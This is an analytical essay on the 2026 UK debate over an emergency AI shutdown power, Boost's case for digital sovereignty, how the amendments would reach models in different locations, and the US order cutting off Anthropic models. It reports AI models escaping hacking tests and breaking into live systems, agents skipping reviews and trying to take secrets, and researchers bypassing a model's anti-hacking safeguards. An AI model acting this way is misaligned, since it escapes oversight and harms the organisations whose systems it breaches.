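# The argument that a UK AI kill switch needs less reliance on foreign technology

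## The September 2026 debate and who made the argument

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, asked the government to take a legal power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. Campaigners and journalists call such a power an AI kill switch. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, backed the idea but said it dealt with only half of the danger, because foreign governments and technology companies can already switch off services that Britain depends on. Boost's remedy is more digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the infrastructure, data and technology it relies on.

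The phrase "kill switch" therefore has two uses in this debate. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, defines a kill switch as any technical means of preventing access to technology. It applies the term both to a shutdown power for UK ministers and to a US government order that cut British users off from two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The shutdown power, which is the Lords' sense of the term, lets ministers stop a system they fear, whereas a foreign cut-off takes away a service that Britain wants to keep.

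### The Bill and the proposed power

Peers made their proposal as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Commons in November 2025. The Bill was not originally about AI. It updates 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services to protect their computer networks. NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), a summary by a British security company, lists the main changes: the rules cover more kinds of organisation, firms must report more about incidents, ministers and regulators gain powers to respond to national security risks, and penalties rise. In a speech introducing the Bill to the Lords in July, reproduced on the parliamentary debates website Westminster Brief, a minister said the newly covered organisations include data centres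 above a certain threshold, firms that run other organisations' IT, and companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances.

The case for the Bill rested on ordinary crime. In the January 2026 Commons debate, which Westminster Brief also carries, the opening speaker described the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for the National Health Service. The attack delayed 11,000 appointments. The National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025.

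AI entered the bill through amendments. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a kill switch in the Commons in May 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants stricter AI regulation, worked with him on it, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The clause, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems running in them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs from the Labour and Conservative benches supported it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI while it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat that arises on its own soil. Miotti uses sovereignty to mean having the switch, whereas Boost later used it to mean British ownership of the technology itself.

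Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons also voted, on 16 June 2026, by 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made the government publish a Digital Sovereignty Strategy covering foreign interference, reliance on foreign technology and support for domestic alternatives. Both parts of Boost's case had therefore come before the Commons as separate proposals three months before Boost combined them.

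The government acknowledged some risk from foreign suppliers. ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* describes the government's own additions to the Bill, proposed in August. They would let ministers order providers of essential services to phase out a supplier that poses a critical national security risk, or forbid them to buy from it. But the government's stated concern was vendors with links to hostile states. Boost's targets are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, all from an allied country.

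### The sequence of events in September

Several incidents over the summer had changed the mood by the time the Lords began detailed work on the Bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations' infrastructure after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models with internet access. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents these disclosures as the background to the new parliamentary proposals.

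UK Parliament's official record of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* dates the first Lords committee sittings to 1 and 3 September. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* traces the kill switch dispute to the first sitting. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who had tabled the kill switch amendment, warned that the security services and regulators had no specific legal mechanism for compelling a shutdown. He had also joined Baroness Kidron in a more modest amendment, included in a list UK Parliament published on 26 August, to probe whether the Bill's definition of a digital service could include "an AI product or service". On 3 September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported the shutdown proposal to technology readers in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, including its supporters' description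 of it as a "vital safety net".

ITPro published Boost's comments four days later, on 7 September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government had not yet answered. Alarm rose further that week when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

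The government rejected the call for a kill switch on Friday 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson's statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and reports the spokesperson's argument that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The statement did not mention dependence on foreign suppliers. The ITPro article came before the government's refusal and does not answer its objection, since Boost was responding to the peers.

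The wider debate continued without Boost. In September, Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines by an AI system's capacity to defeat the human authorities responsible for the country's security. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, which the government also declined to do. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber security Bill. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, which falls well short of a power to shut systems down.

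### Who said what in the ITPro article

The ITPro piece is a news report by Ross Kelly, the site's news and analysis editor. Kelly describes the amendment and quotes two people from the technology industry, who make different points.

Simon Edwards runs SE Labs, a British company that tests security products. He spoke about containing AI. He said that AI tools are becoming more autonomous, that his company has seen some of them "go rogue" at first hand, and that the open question is how far such a system could get before it did serious harm. He wanted lawmakers to give priority to a national cyber strategy that takes AI into account. None of his quoted remarks concerns foreign suppliers or sovereignty, so Boost is the only advocate of reducing foreign dependence in the article.

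The headline also needs care because it joins Boost's phrase about half the problem to the statement that British firms need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. The words quoted from Boost are about the country as a whole, and his one concrete demand is for a procurement policy, which is a matter for government. Kelly supports the point about firms with a survey by the software company Proton on fears of an American cut-off.

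### The argument step by step

Boost gave ITPro a few sentences of comment and left some steps of the reasoning unstated. The full reasoning, with those steps added, follows.

1. AI systems that escape human control could do catastrophic harm, so UK ministers need an emergency power to deactivate them and to switch off data centres.
2. Britain's critical infrastructure, defence systems and digital economy rely too heavily on foreign technology companies.
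3. Those companies, and the foreign governments with authority over them, can withdraw the technology. They therefore hold "an effective kill switch" of their own over Britain.
4. A shutdown power for UK ministers does nothing to prevent a withdrawal from abroad.
5. Technology built and owned in Britain is not exposed to foreign withdrawal in the same way.

Conclusion: Britain should adopt the kill switch and pair it with a procurement policy that puts British technology first.

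Boost states the first three premises and the conclusion outright. The phrase "half the problem" makes sense only if it means the fourth premise. The fifth is missing from the quotations, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because buying British would then move the off switch but leave it in foreign hands.

Readers can easily take three different claims away from all this, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

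The most modest claim is that a kill switch addresses the threat of a runaway AI system, while digital sovereignty addresses the separate threat of a foreign cut-off. A government that has dealt with the first still has to deal with the second. Boost says this plainly, calling the kill switch a "necessary safeguard" and asking for a second policy beside it. The claim would hold even if the kill switch worked perfectly or Parliament never passed it, as long as a foreign cut-off is a serious possibility.

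Boost does not make the more technical claim that the kill switch itself would work better if less of Britain's technology were foreign, though the idea is a natural one, since ministers can give orders to a company in Manchester more easily than to one in California. The closest the article comes is a sentence in which Kelly reports that Boost warned of factors that could impede efforts to introduce a kill switch, but the quotations that follow name no such factor. Readers who combine that sentence with the headline could well conclude that foreign technology would stop the switch from working, but that would be their own inference. It depends on where AI systems run and whom a British order can bind, and Boost offered no evidence on either.

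Boost's boldest claim is that stopping the overreliance on foreign firms is "the best way to eliminate existential security risks". It is also the weakest of the three, because he does not explain which risks are existential. If he means runaway AI, changing the supplier would not obviously help. A British model on British servers could also escape control, and Boost gives no reason for thinking it less likely to. If he means the sudden loss of vital services, he is repeating his point about two threats in stronger terms, without adding support. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of his comments, since it is hard to rank a measure that solves half the problem below one that is supposed to remove the risk altogether.

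### How Boost developed the case

Boost returned to the subject twice before the end of the year, in opinion articles for the technology site TechRadar. In *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty*, published in late October, Boost started from the summer's incidents and asked what follows when unpredictable AI agents handle sensitive data on foreign-owned infrastructure. The incidents are less closely linked to digital sovereignty than the title suggests, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from their developers' security tests, and the nationality of anyone's cloud provider played no part in the escapes.

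The October article adds a legal argument. Boost accuses the hyperscalers of "sovereignty-washing", by which he means advertising a service as sovereign because its servers are in Britain. The location of data does not determine whose law governs the company holding it. Under the CLOUD Act, a US statute, American authorities can compel American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Boost's distinction between location and jurisdiction is fair, but it concerns access to data, and a provider that complies with such a demand can keep serving its customers. Boost treats the loss of legal control over data as if it were a kill switch. His better example is a hypothetical NHS trust that relies on a foreign-hosted AI agent to sort patients by urgency and loses it overnight because of a regulatory dispute in another country.

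He also cites the March 2026 drone and missile strikes on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which knocked out two of the region's three availability zones (separate clusters of data centres). The strikes are a reason to spread computing over many sites, but they have little bearing on ownership, because a missile would have disabled a locally owned building too. He concedes in the article that hyperscalers "undoubtedly have a place" in low-risk, non-sensitive work. The demand is therefore narrower than the September quotations suggested, and the dispute becomes about which systems count as sensitive.

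In early December, Boost centred the argument on jurisdiction in *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* and gave an actual example of a cut-off, which earlier versions had lacked. In March 2022, large Western providers suspended cloud and software services to corporate customers in Russia, in line with government sanctions. The episode shows that suppliers can withdraw services on this scale and will do so when their governments' policy favours it. It is a weaker guide to how likely Britain is to face a similar cut-off, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and the governments imposing the sanctions were its adversaries.

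The article also supplies the missing fifth premise. Boost argues that British law governs sensitive workloads when domestic providers run them. He asks the government to treat computing capacity as critical national infrastructure, like the power grid and the water network, and to support it with shared investment and research incentives. The Bill already does part of this by regulating larger data centres as essential services, but it does so to make them secure, regardless of who owns them.

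Over these three months, half of the original argument disappeared. Neither TechRadar article includes the idea that less foreign technology would make a British kill switch more effective. Nor does either mention the Lords amendment, the government's refusal of it or any shutdown power for UK ministers. Both use "kill switch" only for what foreigners might do to Britain. By December, rogue AI had also dropped out of the argument. Boost's settled position is a case for digital sovereignty that does not depend on a peer's proposal for a kill switch.

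### Civo's commercial interest

Boost has a direct financial stake in the remedy. Civo sells cloud services from British data centres and markets them as sovereign, so a rule that public bodies should buy British first would steer customers towards it. The company announced plans for 40 UK data centres in the same month as the Lords debate. ITPro's *Civo unveils first of 40 planned edge data center sites across UK* reports that the first, in Hertfordshire, will open in 2027 with 8 megawatts of capacity, and that Civo has secured five more sites with a combined 150 megawatts. Some statistics on British firms' interest in sovereignty come from Civo's own research.

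Civo's commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it does not make them false. Others have reached similar conclusions. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, warned in late October that the country risked becoming a "vassal state", according to ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. Its members would gain from the policy much as Civo would. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government and does not sell cloud services, had called in July for a UK AI Sovereignty Plan.

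Civo's products are a stronger reason to doubt the argument than its motives are. The computing power it rents to AI customers comes from processors designed by Nvidia, an American company, and it is already taking orders for Nvidia's next generation. A customer who moves to Civo gets a supplier under British law, but that supplier still needs American chips to expand.

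## What a UK shutdown order could and could not reach

Boost never explained how foreign technology would hinder a British kill switch. The amendments contain enough detail to work this out, because they define when ministers could act and whom they could order.

### How the power would work

Parliament received two versions of the proposal, which share much of their wording. Sobel (2026) put the first to the Commons in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Lord Clement-Jones tabled the second with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

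Under both versions, the power to order a shutdown would have existed only once the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, had made regulations to create it. A government that disliked the idea could have chosen never to make them.

With regulations in place, the minister could act in an "AI security or operational emergency". That requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a network that the Bill covers, which broadly means the computer systems behind essential services.
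2. The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether the system acted on its own or a person directed it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Any one of these is enough, so a long power cut across a region could qualify even if nobody died.

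The tighter limit is that a network must be compromised. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon without compromising a network, the minister would have no power to shut it down, even if a great many lives were at risk. But the Bill defines "compromise" broadly, to include anything that enables unauthorised access to a network, so ministers could probably act on a hidden back door before anyone had used it. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) repeats this definition in full.

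The two versions differ on AI systems that have not been released. Sobel's trigger covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. It would not cover an unreleased model being tested in a laboratory, even if the model escaped and broke into a hospital's network. Clement-Jones's trigger also covers any AI system "operating from data centres", released or not. If the system was unreleased, the minister could shut the data centre but could not order the system itself off, because that option applies only to systems in wide use.

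Campaigners described the Commons version more broadly than its wording allows. Computer Weekly reported Miotti as saying that this version would help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. As drafted, it would help only once the system was in wide use and had contributed to a compromised network.

The versions also differ on who has duties. Sobel's clause places them on data centre operators alone. Clement-Jones adds "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, including companies that sell access to their own models. Under either version, the regulations would have to set requirements for shutdown equipment, a secure channel for the minister's instructions and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat before restarting.

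Failing to make these preparations would be a criminal offence. Sobel's text sets no penalty, while Clement-Jones's allows up to two years in prison. Neither version expressly makes it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself, although the regulations could add a duty to obey. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence or was about to, the minister or a deputy could close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other action needed to control the risk.

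The minister would have seven days to give Parliament a report with reasons, and would have to seek a debate in both Houses. Operators could apply to the High Court over the enforcement steps, such as closing a building, but not over the original order. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The clause provides for written notice after the action, whereas Computer Weekly reported that the government would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown. A government that adopted Clement-Jones's version would have to redraft it, because the new paragraph on prison terms changed the numbering of the later paragraphs, and the duty to give notice now refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers.

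Neither version has come close to passing. Sobel's version gained a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent as sponsors, but the Commons sent the Bill to the Lords in June without it. Clement-Jones's version went to Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and one objection blocks an amendment, so it could not succeed there against the government's wishes.

### The same dangerous model in three places

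If Clement-Jones's version were law, with the regulations in force, and an AI agent were breaking into hospital networks across England, ministers' options would depend on where the agent's model was running.

If an AI system runs in a British-owned data centre in Slough, a shutdown order works much as its supporters intend. The operator, which has the equipment and has rehearsed, receives the instruction over the secure channel and cuts the system off. If the operator refuses, officials can enter the building. The order stops every copy of the model on the premises, but copies elsewhere keep running. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. If the minister has to shut the whole data centre, every other customer in the building also goes offline, possibly including hospitals.

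An Amazon data centre in Slough would also be covered, because both versions define an operator as a person who operates a data centre, whatever their nationality. Its staff are subject to British criminal law, and officials could close the building just as they could a British-owned one. But Amazon may control the site's systems from abroad, which would make it harder for officials to turn off one AI system without cutting power to everything, and the US government might give the company a conflicting instruction. Amazon could also move the work to another country, but so could a British company that rents capacity overseas.

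A shutdown order loses most of its force if the model runs in Virginia and British customers use it over the internet. Sobel's version would do almost nothing in this case, because it places duties only on data centre operators and the Bill regulates data centres in the UK. Clement-Jones's version appears stronger because it defines an AI provider by who can use its systems, so an American developer with many British users would qualify wherever it kept its machines. But neither version expressly applies to conduct abroad, and British courts generally presume that an Act does not apply there unless it makes this clear. By contrast, the directions on risky suppliers that ministers proposed in August expressly cover services supplied from outside the UK and can require someone to act in another country.

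A developer with offices and revenue in Britain might well comply anyway, most likely by blocking British users. That would help if a British customer had directed the agent to attack the hospitals, but it would not stop an attacker elsewhere, who would not need a British account. Hospitals that used the same model for their own work would also lose access to it. The US government has far more leverage over American developers. In June, one of its orders led to British users losing access to two of Anthropic's models. The US also has a proposed shutdown law, the AI Kill Switch Act, but British ministers would have no say in its use.

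A government that cannot reach an attacker's machines can still switch off its own systems, as the UK government did in response to an attack in November. On the 27th the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, announced disruption to its online services, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the Prime Minister told MPs the attackers had used AI tools and that the government had taken services offline as a precaution. A minister cannot order the shutdown of an AI system that nobody has found, and the government has not publicly identified the attackers or the AI they used.

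These cases show fairly clearly that a British kill switch depends much more on where the model runs than on who owns the data centre, so using less foreign technology would not by itself make the switch work much better. Moving the model from a British company's data centre to an American company's in the same town barely changes what ministers can do, but moving it from Slough to Virginia, under the same American owner, takes away most of their power over it. A new Amazon data centre in Britain would extend the switch's reach about as far as a new Civo one of the same size.

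British ownership can help when the machines are abroad. A British company that ran a model in Norway would probably still have directors and assets in Britain, and a clearly drafted law could allow action against both. This is the strongest argument that British suppliers make the switch more effective, but it is limited because it covers only the dangerous models that British companies run.

The switch could also drive away some of the computing it is meant to control. Under Sobel's version, only data centres in Britain would have to pay for equipment and drills and risk prosecution, so a company could avoid these burdens by serving British customers from Dublin. Clement-Jones's duty on AI providers would partly close this loophole if foreign companies obeyed it. Nobody knows how many companies would move, because the cost of staying would depend on regulations that have not been written.

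### Dangers that begin abroad

The government replied on 11 September that blocking models in Britain would not stop their misuse elsewhere, an argument that relied on the Virginia case. This is true, but the amendment was not meant to stop AI development abroad. If the model were running in Slough, a shutdown order could end the attack, and the government did not explain why ministers should not have the power to issue one. LBC also reported officials as saying that the government was considering more targeted measures, so the refusal left some room for legislation.

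Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went further. He warned that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US", and TechRadar took its headline from that warning. He is concerned about a system capable enough to overpower a country that had no part in building it. A domestic switch does little against that, and he would rather Britain put its effort into diplomacy.

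His objection is convincing for the most extreme danger but less so for lesser emergencies. A criminal gang's agent on rented British servers could do serious damage long before anyone built a superintelligence, and a switch might stop it. A government can also legislate for a shutdown power while negotiating with Washington, since the two approaches compete for few resources.

Burnham has since turned to diplomacy. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, and he told MPs on 30 November that he wanted AI safety at the top of its agenda. He is seeking agreement that AI should do what people want, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check their work, and that the technology should be kept from bad actors. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)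 calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". The plan at least involves the governments with authority over the leading developers, but it is still only a plan, and nothing in Burnham's list commits one country to shut down a system at another's request.

Both objections also count against Boost's boldest claim, that relying less on foreign firms would best remove existential risks. If an American laboratory loses control of a model, renting NHS servers from Civo rather than Amazon would not affect what the model does. Changing Britain's suppliers cannot change what developers build in California, and Britain would still be connected to the global internet even if it bought all its technology at home.

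### Finding something to switch off

Even within Britain, a shutdown order needs a definite target. A large organisation may use models from several suppliers, connect them to its own software through agents, and buy other services with AI built in, so no single switch controls everything. Turning off one model may leave the damage spreading through another system, or stop a service that nobody knew depended on it.

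Miller's LBC opinion article, *Cyber security*, suggests how hard the tracing can be. His company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own AI agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. All of this happened 50 to 100 steps into a task. This is one company's account of its own agents, but if a business can find such behaviour only by watching closely, a minister is unlikely to spot it from outside.

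The compulsory drills would partly help, because data centres and AI providers would have to work out in advance how to stop a system. But the proposed duties do not cover hospitals or energy companies that have built AI into their daily work, and they do not include a plan for keeping essential services running once the AI stops. The minister could therefore have to choose between two kinds of disruption with little idea of which is worse. This is a stronger reason to prepare users as well as data centres than to have no shutdown power, because a bad enough attack could make even a clumsy shutdown the better option.

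### The clause the government added instead

A month after refusing the kill switch, the government changed its tone. On 12 October Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "act beyond their instructions" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he also said in a speech that much of the technology on which the country's security will depend is being developed abroad, and called this a question of "democratic power". That is close to Boost's premise about dependence, though the government had refused the kill switch Boost wanted to pair with it.

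The amendment followed on 19 October. According to Miller, it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper reports that further regulations and an industry consultation will follow, so the amendment's practical effect is still largely undecided.

Accounts of the clause's reach differ. A few days before the government tabled it, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, complained to IT Pro that the minister's plans contained no obligation on AI developers. She feared that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the opinion website UnHerd, interprets the finished clause as giving ministers very broad discretion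 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers run tests of their own, with sanctions for those that refuse.

The Bill could reach companies abroad through its category of "critical supplier". Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the rules. This route to a foreign developer is more promising than the kill switch amendments because it starts with a British customer that regulators already supervise. Enforcement remains uncertain. A developer with a large British business has a reason to cooperate, but the publisher of an open-weight model may have no British business to penalise and may not know who is using its model.

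Whatever the clause's scope, these accounts describe powers to investigate and test, but not to shut anything down. In the hospital example, officials could demand to know how the agent got in and perhaps make its developer test for the same fault, but they could not use the clause to order the model shut off during the attack. Narayan told the Commons that the government must be able to "contain the risks" of such an incident, but he did not say what legal power it would use.

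The proposed directions on risky suppliers come closer to a kill switch, because they could make an essential service disable a product it already uses. The order would go to the British user, so it would work even if the supplier were abroad. The user would lose the product, as it would if a foreign supplier cut it off, but the order would not stop the supplier's machines. The procedure suits a planned withdrawal better than an emergency. Ministers would first have to make regulations naming the organisations, or types of organisation, that could receive such orders. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, though in urgent cases it could do so afterwards, within 28 days. Ministers would also have to give recipients a reasonable time to comply.

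MPs had a chance to examine the AI clause in late November, after the Lords had added it to the Bill, although Smith had expected a debate on 26 October to be the only real opportunity. Miller reports that when the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that the clause acts too late. The agent that tried to get HelmGuard's secrets caused no incident, so at most the company would have reported it voluntarily.

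The Bill was not yet law when Burnham appeared before MPs on 30 November; IBTimes UK's report on the hearing described it as something the government planned to pass. Burnham told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Bill's AI clause would help officials find out how people had lost control of a system, but it would not give ministers a new way to regain it.

### The risk of slower access to models

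Smith's main objection is that the October clause could leave Britain waiting longer for the best models. She argues that Britain has no frontier developer of general-purpose AI and needs foreign models for defence as well as business. Narayan stated that government teams in two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, which supports Smith's point about defence. If a new model can find flaws that the last one missed, a delay of a few weeks gives attackers elsewhere a head start.

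Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI as evidence that delays already happen. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the US.

Smith attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but the October clause cannot have caused any of them because it was not in force. Smith also describes it as the first power of its kind over AI in Britain, so any regulatory cause must lie in older rules, such as those on data protection. The European figure gives a rough idea of how much delay heavier regulation might cause, because the EU has a dedicated AI law and Britain does not. The gap is four percentage points, and other differences between the two markets could explain some of it. Even in the EU, 89% of releases were not delayed. Every release counts equally in these percentages, though one late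 model with new hacking abilities could matter more than ten late updates to a chatbot.

Developers and the US government can restrict access for reasons unrelated to British law. In September, LBC reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. A month later, Narayan told MPs that talks with the developers and the US government had preserved the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. An information-gathering clause did not cause the reported restriction in September, and leaving the clause out of the Bill would not have guaranteed access.

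The objection applies more strongly to some of the peers' other proposals. Baroness Kidron, with Clement-Jones and Harding, proposed "red lines" under which certain AI products would need the institute's approval before anyone could offer them in the UK. Such a requirement delays releases by design, and a developer might decide that the British market was not worth the wait. A kill switch would delay nothing until a minister used it, apart from the time companies needed to install the equipment and rehearse. On the evidence so far, the October clause is closer to the kill switch than to the red lines, unless later regulations require developers to finish their tests before releasing a model in Britain.

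## How a foreign government or supplier can cut Britain off

Boost's third premise is that foreign governments and companies already hold "an effective kill switch" over Britain. He gave no example in September, but the best one came that June, when an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two AI models worldwide, including in Britain.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different protections. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cyber security.

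Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central instruction, which required the company, until further notice, to apply for a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21pm in Washington, 10:21pm on a Friday in London. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

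The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, but did not require the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the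 same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the lesson for Britain is much the same whoever was right, because an ally lost the service as a side effect of the US government's response to what it saw as a risk from China and Russia.

### A new use of export law

An export control is a law that restricts the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. The US Commerce Department can apply one to a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department keeps these letters private and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

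Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence user. That regulation covers specific countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to civilians in Britain.

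It is also doubtful whether remote use of a model counts as an export. When someone in Britain uses Fable 5, the model stays on the company's servers, and the user receives its answers but not its parameters or source code. The department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none.

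Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that a foreign laboratory could ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the department's rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

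Whether remote use of software counts as an export matters to Britain for more than AI models. If it does, the department could in principle require a licence for almost any American cloud service, including the hyperscalers' storage and computing. Mayer Brown warns that this reasoning could extend export controls to a wide range of activity they have not covered before. If remote use is not an export, the US government would need a different law to require such licences.

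On 18 June members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the required consultation and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, far sooner than a contested lawsuit would normally finish.

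### What Britain lost and how the government responded

Accounts differ on how much damage the order did in Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and found their tools disabled without warning, but it names none of them. The New Statesman (2026) judged the disruption minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. The second account is more convincing, because a hospital could hardly have tested a new model and come to depend on it between a Tuesday and a Friday, and a firm that had rushed could go back to the model it was using the week before.

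The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users were defending important systems and Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic's statements mention international partners in Project Glasswing but name no British ones.

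The British government was cautious in public. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before release and that the government was in touch with Washington. She pointed out that Americans had lost the models too and declined to discuss American export decisions. Narayan was more direct, saying the ban had implications for defence because the most capable models now have a role in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security.

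Britain did not get an exemption, and it is unclear whether it asked for one. The Next Web repeats a *Telegraph* report that Sir Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House, and that a source close to President Trump put the chance of a British exemption at zero. Patricia Miller (2026), in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*, reports that the British government denied seeking one.

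The episode worried officials even after it had ended. 72news.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a government study of what a ban on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products would do to British business and cyber security. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, its chair, Chi Onwurah, told Computer Weekly that without a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities the government risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners".

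### How access came back

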